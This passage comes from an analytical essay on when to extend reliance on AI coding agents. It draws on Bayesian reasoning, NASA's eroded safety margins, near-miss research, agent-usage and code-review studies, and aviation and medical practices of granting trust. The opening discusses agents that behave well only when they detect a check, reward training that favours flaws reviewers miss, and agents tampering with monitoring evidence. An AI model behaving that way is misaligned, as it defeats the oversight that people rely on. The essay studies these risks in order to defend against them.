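Random sampling from ordinary work also helps when an agent behaves differently if it sees signs of a check, which can happen without any scheming. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. The cars passed the laboratory tests, but the results gave regulators no evidence about the exhaust on the road.

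Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Let H be the hypothesis that the agent behaves well everywhere, and S the hypothesis that it behaves well only where it detects a check. Suppose the team gives S a probability of 1% to begin with. After a clean run, the probability of S is

P(S | clean) = P(clean | S) × P(S) / [P(clean | S) × P(S) + P(clean | H) × P(H)]

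If the agent always detects a check, a checked run is certain to be clean under either hypothesis. The calculation is then

P(S | clean) = (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01

The probability stays at 1% after the run, and it is still 1% after thirty thousand runs. The team could distinguish the two hypotheses from the runs that nobody checks, but it doesn't know how those went.

The result changes if the agent sometimes misses the signs of a check. Suppose that, under S, it misses them one time in a hundred and misbehaves whenever it does. Each checked run then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the probability of 300 clean runs in a row is about 5%. After such a record, the team's estimate for S falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If the agent misbehaves only a tenth of the times it misses the signs, the same record lowers the estimate only to about 0.7%. A long record can therefore still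 be evidence against S, but that evidence weakens as checks become easier to spot or misbehaviour becomes rarer.

Economists have studied the same problem with people. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can demonstrate reliability. Even a person whose interests conflict with the truster's can benefit from building a reputation by being accurate and useful for a long time, and in some situations from then exploiting it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, had asked why people build reputations early in a series of dealings when some formal models with a fixed number of rounds predict that they won't. They found that adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs was enough for the models to predict reputation-building.

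Imagine a bookkeeper who would steal if it paid. His job is worth $200,000 to him over the years he has left in it, and he handles an account of $20,000. He would lose more than he gained by stealing, so he keeps perfect books. After ten years, his employer puts him in charge of $2 million because of that record. The record was good evidence of what he would do with $20,000, but he now stands to gain more than he would lose, so he would steal.

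Moving an agent from the reporting page to the payment code follows the same pattern as the bookkeeper's case, but the bookkeeper has a career to protect and a plan that lasts for years. A coding agent that starts each session afresh can't easily save up credibility for later. Sobel's theory is also reassuring in one way, because it explains why long arrangements can work without binding contracts. Still, an agent could end up with S-like behaviour without planning anything. If developers train a model by rewarding work that reviewers approve, they favour work that looks good to reviewers, which may have flaws the reviewers can't see.

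How well current models recognize tests matters a great deal here, and the evidence from AISI's incident is mixed. AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If they believed it was an exercise, the error is the opposite of Volkswagen's, because an agent may do things in a test that it would not do to real people. Test recognition can therefore make an agent's record better or worse than its behavior in ordinary use, and someone who knows only the results can't tell which.

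Emissions researchers avoided this problem by measuring Volkswagens on the road, where the software did not recognize a test. The software team can do the same by waiting until the agent has finished its ordinary work and then choosing at random which changes to read, so that the agent has no test to detect. The team must also review the agent's commands, since a random sample of code would reveal little about them. Eurasia Review adds that the agent must not be able to rewrite the evidence a monitoring system relies on.

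A team can't run a realistic, harmless test of whether an agent would empty the company's bank account, because a convincing test would need the real account. For actions like that, a better option is a limit that works under both hypotheses, such as giving the agent no power to make payments. The team then doesn't need the record to rule out S.

### When success itself cuts the margin

The remaining threat to a record is how the people who keep it react to its results. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, compare rival theories of what one outcome implies about the next. In one, neither success nor failure changes the odds, as with coin flips. In another, success makes the next success less likely because people relax, and failure makes it more likely because they fix things. In the opposite theory, success makes the next success more likely and failure makes it less likely, as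 would happen if people improved with practice.

Separating the odds of success from people's beliefs about them resolves part of the disagreement. Laplace's rule, like the coin theory, assumes that an agent's success rate is fixed, yet a reasonable observer still grows more confident with every success. This becomes a problem if confidence rises while the odds fall. Starbuck and Milliken think this happened at NASA, where repeated success and gradual acclimatization changed what decision-makers believed about the next flight. Meanwhile, engineers and managers with partly inconsistent goals tried to learn from experience, and what they learned led them to make cuts. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. In their account, it lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

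The mechanism makes sense because a safety margin protects against events that haven't happened yet. After a long run of successes it looks like waste, and someone with a budget will ask why the organization is paying for it. *Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites Starbuck and Milliken as saying that at NASA an "acceptable risk" merely meant one that followed precedent. Vaughan traced the phrase to a written procedure. Both accounts can be true, since engineers following the procedure could still have judged risks by comparing them with the last flight.

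Fine-tuning, in the sense of trimming precautions after each run of successes, can defeat the rule of three even if the team reads every change. Suppose the agent starts with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. After 300 clean changes the team stops writing detailed instructions, and the rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. After another 300 it stops testing changes on a copy of the data first, and the rate doubles again to 1 in 500. The chance of 900 clean changes in a row is about 35%, so many teams would get that far. Such a team would calculate a ceiling of 0.33% from its 900 runs, although most of them took place under precautions it has since dropped. If it then felt justified in trimming again and the rate doubled once more, the rate would be 0.4%, above the ceiling.

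The rules for certifying the shuttle's engines went through a similar series of steps. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to certify. NASA then applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. The earliest cracks in the pump blades were found at 1,375 seconds, in units adjusted to full power, and NASA made that the limit for those blades, which removed the factor of two. Officials defended the limit by pointing out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. Feynman replied that two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have formed at any time between then and 1,375, and later experiments did find some at 1,150.

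Feynman explains the slide differently from Starbuck and Milliken. He blames the schedule, because engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet the original, conservative criteria, so people changed the criteria, using arguments that sounded logical, to certify flights in time. On this view, people used past success to justify changes they made because of schedule pressure. If success itself leads people to loosen criteria, an organization should worry most when things are going well, but if pressure does, it should worry most when it is behind. A software team with a good record and a backlog has both reasons to worry.

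Feynman also describes a NASA group that kept testing thoroughly despite repeated success. Programmers checked the shuttle's onboard software line by line, then in larger and larger pieces, and a separate group then tried to break it as if it were a customer. In all the years of changes, these tests had found only about six unexpected errors, each taken very seriously. Managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, which is the reasoning Starbuck and Milliken describe. Feynman said NASA must resist these suggestions because a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another, and new payloads kept requiring changes. He argued that NASA should save money by requesting fewer changes and testing each one as thoroughly as before.

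So success doesn't make trimming inevitable, at least where someone independent has the job of finding faults. Trimming can also stop before a disaster if people treat a small failure as a failure. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied space launches and concluded that organizations can learn more from their failures than from their successes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A software team has an advantage over NASA here, because its failures can be small, frequent and inexpensive, as long as it lets the agent fail where the team can undo the damage.

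Removing safeguards is sometimes right, because a team that never did so would keep useless ones forever. To keep its record useful as evidence, the team should remove one safeguard at a time and restart the count after each removal, because the earlier successes happened with more safeguards in place. It should also log how often each safeguard caught something. If trial runs on a copy of the data have caught no faults in 300 changes, the team can estimate that it needs them for at most about 1% of changes, and weigh that against the resources they use, just as it would for a reader's time. If they caught four, its unbroken run of successes depended partly on the safeguard it was about to remove.

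## Do people extend reliance for good reasons?

A team that restarts its count of clean runs whenever it removes a safeguard has good reason for its growing confidence. Psychologists studied whether people behave this way long before people relied on AI agents, and the results are discouraging.

### Lucky escapes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss in which chance averted failure, or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the failed manager significantly differently from both.

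A software team makes the same mistake if it logs a run that deleted a database table as clean because a colleague happened to have a copy. If the previous 300 runs were clean, this error would halve the team's estimate of the chance of trouble on the next task, from 2 in 303 to 1 in 303 by Laplace's rule.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous. In one version, students with payoffs at stake planned daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage.

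Earlier escapes are some evidence of safety, so these participants could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. Someone who thinks failure is as likely as before, but now takes the gamble, hasn't learned anything about the hazard. They speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and estimates of probability from following rules.

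How people hear about a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterward. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who also learned of an earlier near miss that had done no harm were less likely to take protective measures than those who knew of no near miss or learned of one with prominent signs of harm. Their general optimism had changed, but not their appetite for risk. An incident log that reads "table deleted, restored from copy, no impact" is probably closer to the harmless version, and one that lists the customer records the company nearly lost is probably closer to the version with signs of harm.

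The same researchers and Matthew Cronin write more generally that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes their abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

This research applies directly to an agent's harmless slips, but much less to months in which nobody noticed a problem. The experimenters told participants about the near misses, whereas a team that reads one change in ten may never learn of most of its near misses. The participants also made their choices in invented situations, without the colleagues and logs that might correct a team's mistake. At NASA, though, the formal reviews that might have corrected the mistake instead supported it with numbers and signed approvals.

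### From autopilots to agents

Researchers studying people who work with automation had already found that people rely on it both too much and too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it when it would help "disuse". John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust should match what the automation can do and change when its capability does.

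Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that people who use AI agents now delegate discretion as well as action. An agent receives a goal and decides how to pursue it, so users have to examine its assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its output to know whether it worked properly.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same code can call for different evidence in different settings. If a developer reads it before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct. If an agent merges it unread, the team also needs to know how bad a mistake could be and how soon anyone would notice. Reliance can also carry over from one agent's work to another's. A developer who approves one agent's design and never revisits it still relies on that design in all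 the code a second agent writes from it. The paper's framework is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it explains why a count of approvals can understate how much a person relies on agents.

### How users of Claude Code change with experience

The best figures on how supervision changes come from usage records in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Wu and colleagues cite. The records cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned off permission prompts entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is Claude's work from when it starts until it stops).

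Anthropic interprets these numbers as a change of strategy. New users review each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. But someone who uses Claude Code for 20 hours a week, which Anthropic has since given as the average, will see many permission prompts and may start approving them by reflex, as the Google Cloud developers did.

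The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures less generously, writing in a heading that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since a rise from 5% to 9% is nearly a doubling but only four percentage points. The figures don't show whether the supervision is better targeted, because that depends on how often Claude goes wrong.

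New users interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in 9%. If Claude goes off course in 10% of turns for both groups, new users interrupt at most half of those turns and experienced users at most nine tenths, which would be a real improvement. But if experienced users set harder tasks, on which Claude goes off course in 30% of turns, they interrupt at most three tenths of those turns. Anthropic concedes that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions, and it published no failure rates by level of experience.

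Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Claude classified the reasons, and this list leaves some out, but interruptions shouldn't all be counted as successful checks.

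The experienced users were also unusually active. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and had run 750 sessions by the time the study came out on 18 February had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such keen users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start, so some of the increase may reflect differences between people rather than changes in the same people over time. Everyone also starts with approval prompts by default, so some users may only be switching to the setting they would have chosen on the first day.

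For other companies' agents, which use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, the study found some visible human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This looks more worrying at first, but Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

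Complex work isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and people did seem to give agents less freedom when more was at stake. Agents sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while those retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few kinds of work scored high on both. Claude also assigned these scores, and it gave agents trading cryptocurrency on their own a risk score of only 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real.

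On this evidence, many people who stop approving every action still supervise the agent, at least in programming, where they can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where judging an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. It also recommends against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic benefits when people use its agents more freely, but a requirement that led people to approve actions reflexively would still add little safety.

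### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

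Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase would have happened without AI. The researchers' main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI accounts for a gain of about 1.5 times. By the end of the period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

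Review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in volume. The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, or 310 for every 100 then. On these figures, reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the earlier 100 and 65 of the later 310, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

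A shortage of reviewers explains the reduced scrutiny better than a judgment that the AI had earned it. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had come to trust the AI in particular, they would probably have skipped its work more often than other work. But when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the rest to get a human review.

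A check is harder to keep up when reviewers are overloaded, which can be a good reason to drop it. But the company would still need to estimate what the dropped reviews would have caught, and it couldn't do that from its usual measures of quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

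A flat revert rate is what one would see if the AI's code was as good as the old code, or if the automated reviewers were catching what people used to catch. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone undoes it, so the revert rate is roughly

share of changes with a fault × chance that someone notices the fault and undoes the change

If 4% of changes have a fault and people notice and undo half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% have a fault and people notice and undo only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the faults left in the code triple from 2 to 6 per 100 changes. Having fewer human reviewers could plausibly reduce the chance of noticing faults. So the team can't tell from a flat revert rate alone whether it reflects warranted trust or erosion.

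Developers can also repair a fault with a further change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. As a partial test, they checked what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But the test would miss faults found a month later or repaired by a colleague.

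In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This result doesn't show that colleagues undid the AI's own changes less often.

The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out a slower decline. They chose a company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. Other companies may also cut review by less, or do the remaining review more carefully.

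### Who gets less review elsewhere

Broader data suggest that a small group of people accounts for much of the decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations, mostly prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, the same as in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so prolific AI users seem to account for it.

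The review rate for contributors labeled "fleet operators" in the study fell below 30%, but some of that decline came from changes in which projects were active. In a constant set of projects, the rate fell only about ten points, from about 50% in early 2024 to about 40%. So these contributors already received much less review than others before they had agents. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which is a sign of less attention, according to the study.

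*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a worse pattern in open-source projects, where anybody may offer a change. When people worked without AI, maintainers took longer to accept changes from contributors who had no ownership of the code than from core members. When people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership got their changes accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. These may have been simpler changes, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a formal review. Even so, contributors who know the code less well are less able to catch an agent's mistakes, so maintainers have more reason to check their changes closely. If this pattern holds generally, maintainers are extending reliance in the wrong places.

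### Scientists who check agents for a living

People do examine agents' work closely when that is their job. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary laboratory work. The team turns jobs such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot into tasks it can repeat with different agents and instructions. It runs the agents under conditions it has fixed beforehand, without watching them continuously, then examines the results and logs and asks whether scientists would accept the method.

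This closer review found faults in work that looked finished. In some cases the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, and in others the reference the team used for comparison was wrong. Someone who only glanced at the result would have counted many of these runs as clean.

Passi and Singh describe three ways to supervise an agent: steering it beforehand through instructions and permissions, monitoring it as it works, and auditing what it did afterwards. All three require the user to know the system's limits, see what it does, and be able to control it. A pause button, for example, is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. This matters for judging the users in the other studies, because a reviewer who approves without comment may lack the time, expertise or information to do better. Passi and Singh's report argues that the companies that build and deploy agents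 share responsibility for those gaps.

They also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. This is plausible. A person who reads twenty changes a day finds about one bad change every day if one in twenty is bad. If one in a thousand is bad, they find one about every ten weeks, and may well have stopped concentrating by then. But complacency doesn't necessarily make things worse overall. If an agent gets 5% of changes wrong and the reviewer catches four fifths of the mistakes, 1 bad change in 100 gets through. If an agent gets 0.1% wrong and the reviewer catches nothing, 1 in 1,000 gets through. The danger is greater when the reviewer stops paying attention because the agent did well on easy tasks, and the agent then moves to harder ones. The laboratory doesn't test complacency, since its scientists are looking for faults.

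### Evidence of caution

Other findings suggest that people are more suspicious of AI's work than of human work. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with these changes, since the number of rounds of revision did not change. At the same time, though, the company was reviewing a smaller share of its changes.

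Public projects show a similar mixture. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments on average than human ones, and infers that reviewers engage more actively with them. Yet projects merged the pull requests of all five agents faster, on average, than human ones. Codex's were merged fastest and drew the fewest comments, possibly because people give it simpler, better-defined tasks. Comment counts are an imperfect measure of reviewer engagement because automated tools also write comments. At the company in the other study, such tools wrote about half the comments, which the researchers removed before counting.

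*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier reports that projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. Reviewers may be stricter with agents, or the agents' work may be worse, and we can't tell which from merge rates. The paper's own analysis of 40,214 pull requests found that the submitter's attributes had the most influence on whether a change was merged, for both human and agent work. Judging a change by its submitter is reasonable when the submitter wrote it or at least read it, but the submitter's attributes are weaker evidence when an agent wrote the change and the submitter didn't read it.

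The survey most often cited for developers' caution predates today's agents. Jenny Liang, Chenyang Yang and Brad Myers surveyed 410 developers about programming assistants, which suggest code as a person types, and published the results in 2024. According to Pranav V and colleagues, the survey found that even daily users initially accepted few of the suggestions. Liang and her co-authors reported that developers who avoided the tools did so mainly because the code didn't meet their requirements or because they had trouble steering the tool. These are sensible reasons because they are based on what the tools did.

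Pranav V and colleagues take the low acceptance rate as a sign that developers actively adjust their trust. That may be right, but rejecting most suggestions is under-reliance only if many of them were good. Rejecting a suggestion is also much easier than rejecting an agent's work. A developer can ignore an unwanted line by typing on, but rejecting a finished change of several hundred lines means explaining why and perhaps starting again. The survey is fair evidence that developers judged early assistants critically, but weak evidence about how they treat agents now.

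Anthropic makes a stronger claim of under-reliance. It argues that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more independence than people allow them. It compares an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours with its own finding that even the longest turns in Claude Code ran for about 42 minutes. The company concedes that these figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures how long a person would need and the second how long the model ran. A sensible user would also want to follow a task closely if the agent fails at it half the time. Close supervision may therefore be warranted, and the comparison doesn't show that people are underusing the agent.

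### The missing failure rate

None of these studies measures both how often the agent failed on the work people stopped checking and whether people checked less as that failure rate fell. Both are needed to judge whether people extend reliance for good reasons.

The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Reliance seems to have grown along with performance, but whether it grew faster depends on the starting success rate, which Anthropic's post does not report. If the success rate rose from 20% to 40%, the failure rate fell from 80% to 60%, a drop of a quarter, which is smaller than the drop in interventions. If it rose from 40% to 80%, the failure rate fell by two thirds, more than interventions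 did. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged per session.

Changes in the models don't explain the growth in reliance well either. The 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. If users had been responding only to more capable models, it should have jumped when new ones came out, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were building trust, people were setting more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving. Users could have been learning from good results that the models they already had deserved more freedom, or they could equally have been getting used to leaving Claude alone, as people in the near-miss experiments came to feel safer without lowering their estimate of the danger.

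Dillon and Tinsley could separate those explanations because they gave participants the failure data and asked how they interpreted it. He and colleagues can count the changes that nobody reviewed, but they can't tell how many were faulty. The company's developers didn't know that either when they stopped reviewing them.

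## How do other fields extend trust step by step?

Unlike the developers who stopped reviewing changes, an airline that wants to fly twin-engine planes farther from the nearest airport must first show how often its engines fail. Hospitals have a looser procedure for letting trainee doctors work with less supervision as they improve. In both fields, success leads to more authority, and hardly anyone calls this deviance.

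### Twin-engine planes over the ocean

A two-engine plane that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. In 1953 the United States restricted two-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow longer distances under conditions known as ETOPS, which then stood for extended twin-engine operations. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, with 207 minutes for the North Pacific in 2000. Since 2007 the FAA has also allowed 240 minutes or more in some remote areas.

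Each step has a limit on the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the technical standard for aircraft makers, defines the rate as a 12-month average across all planes worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. Under the basic method, those planes must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours together. The last column below is the permitted rate multiplied by the length of the diversion.

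| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on that diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | about 1 in 18,000 |

Up to 240 minutes, the FAA lowered the maximum engine shutdown rate faster than it extended the distance planes could fly from an airport, so a plane that lost one engine became less likely to lose the other before landing. Beyond 240 minutes, the required rate stays the same, so that risk rises with distance. The FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* limits these longer flights to specified pairs of cities. It also requires the airline to have flown for two years with a limit of 180 minutes or more, including one year at 240.

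The 250,000 hours alone are not conclusive evidence. The 180-minute standard allows five shutdowns over that many hours, and a fleet whose true rate was double the limit would still have five or fewer about 7% of the time. The maker therefore also has to list every shutdown, flameout and loss of thrust control, with its circumstances and cause. The software team needs the same kind of log for its agent's stray edits.

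The FAA approves each airline separately from the plane. Originally, an airline needed a year's experience with the plane before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before it could fly at 180. The airline also has to fly validation flights on the proposed routes while FAA staff watch, and the FAA can require a real diversion. A local FAA office makes a recommendation, headquarters reviews it, and the agency's director of flight standards decides.

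An airliner can also qualify without a service record. In 1990 Boeing persuaded the FAA that a new airliner could have 180-minute approval from its first day in service, and the Boeing 777 became the first to get it. European regulators gave it only 120 minutes at first, and asked airlines for a year of trouble-free flying before allowing 180. The FAA's "Early ETOPS" method replaces the record with deliberately hard tests. The maker has to fly the longest diversions on one engine, take a tested engine completely apart, and track every problem until it is resolved. A combined method requires 15,000 engine-hours and most of these tests instead of the 250,000 hours.

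Airlines asked for several of these extensions, so there was commercial pressure here, as there was at NASA. But the FAA set a condition for each extension before anyone used it, and an airline that couldn't meet the condition had to stay closer to land.

### Losing the minutes

An airline keeps tracking its engine shutdowns after it has approval. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, it must look for common causes across its whole operation if its shutdown rate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport and 0.03 for the next band. An airline with ten twin-engine planes, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would exceed the lower threshold with its third shutdown in a year. The FAA can then start a special evaluation, restrict the airline's flights and require repairs.

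In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, as the aviation news service AIN reported in *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Several of these engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors kept finding cracked blades. Rolls-Royce then found that some compressor blades vibrate heavily at high thrust in certain conditions, which can eventually break them. After losing one engine, pilots normally turn the other up to its maximum continuous thrust and may hold it there until they land, so a diversion was the situation most likely to make the second engine fail.

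The table above assumes that the second engine fails at its ordinary rate, which was wrong for these engines. Ordinary flights, with both engines running at cruising thrust, could do little to reveal the mistake. The Early ETOPS tests do include long diversions at maximum continuous thrust, but a few test flights are unlikely to reveal fatigue that builds up over time.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes the danger of losing both engines but cites no flight on which this had happened. The FAA put the order into effect the day it was published, without the usual consultation. It gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals and banned extended flights for planes with three of the engine models. European regulators let engines with new or refurbished blades keep the longer limit for 300 flights, which they could do because they knew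 the cause. The FAA reduced what the planes could do, whereas NASA had responded to cracked blades in the shuttle's engines by redefining failure.

### Trainee doctors

No trainee doctor has anything like 250,000 hours of experience, and so hospitals depend much more on judgment. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed organizing that judgment around what he called "entrustable professional activities". Each one is a piece of clinical work that a supervisor can hand over, such as admitting a patient with chest pain or removing an appendix. Supervisors decide separately for each activity how much supervision the trainee needs, usually on a five-level scale:

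1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the work with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the work alone, and the supervisor can come quickly if needed.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

The scale measures trust in a trainee separately for each activity. A trainee may be at level 4 for admitting patients and level 2 for removing an appendix, and a high level in one doesn't automatically raise the other.

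Supervisors decide every day whether to leave a trainee alone with a particular patient, but the training program makes the lasting decisions. In the United States, a committee of at least three faculty members reviews each trainee's progress and advises the program director, who has the final say. They can draw on short observations, case discussions, simulations, the trainee's notes, and reports from nurses and other colleagues. They also consider whether the trainee is truthful about what they did and asks for help when out of their depth.

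In one useful format, a supervisor takes a case the trainee has just handled well and asks what they would have done if the patient had been pregnant or had started to bleed. The answers provide some evidence about how the trainee would handle situations they haven't yet met, which a count of past successes would not provide.

These judgments are much weaker evidence than an engine count. Supervisors often observe trainees too little to judge them well, and two supervisors can rate the same performance differently because one is stricter or knows the trainee better. On a busy night a trainee may work alone because nobody is free to watch, much as the company's developers merged changes that nobody had time to review. Nancy Dudek and colleagues reported in 2005 that supervisors sometimes pass trainees they think should fail, for reasons that include poor documentation, the prospect of an appeal,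 and a lack of remedial training.

The committees can also advance trainees by default. Karen Hauer and colleagues, including ten Cate, interviewed 34 directors of training programs in California in 2013. Most described reviews that focused on finding trainees in difficulty. A trainee could easily pass such a review because nobody had complained, and a weak trainee whom few people had watched would look the same as a strong one.

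### What the two practices have in common

Airlines and hospitals share five features, although hospitals apply some of them loosely:

1. Someone defines the step in advance. An airline knows what a 180-minute limit permits before it applies, and a trainee knows what level 3 permits.
2. The evidence matches the step. A lower shutdown rate goes with a longer diversion, and a good record of admitting patients doesn't qualify anyone to operate.
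3. People keep monitoring after they have granted the authority.
4. The decision belongs to someone who can refuse it.
5. There is a way back to closer supervision, and using it doesn't require an accident.

The fourth feature depends heavily on how independent that person is. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing's own employees, acting for the FAA, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. So the agency that promptly cut the 787's limit was a poor check on another Boeing plane in the same period. A software team of five has no regulator, but it can at least leave the decision to someone who isn't waiting for the release.

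The fifth feature works differently in the two fields. A supervisor can go back into the room at any moment, and this is so routine that it carries little stigma. Dudek's supervisors explained that formally holding a trainee back is much harder. In aviation, even a large reduction can happen within days, because the FAA needs only a reason to believe the planes are unsafe and doesn't have to prove that an airline did anything wrong.

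### What carries over to AI

The FAA approves a specific combination of plane and engine, and airlines are expected to submit substantial changes to their procedures before making them. AI companies usually replace their models within months, sometimes on a date the customer didn't choose, and only part of the old model's record applies to the new one. If a rule required a year at each level, the company would often replace the model before the year was up.

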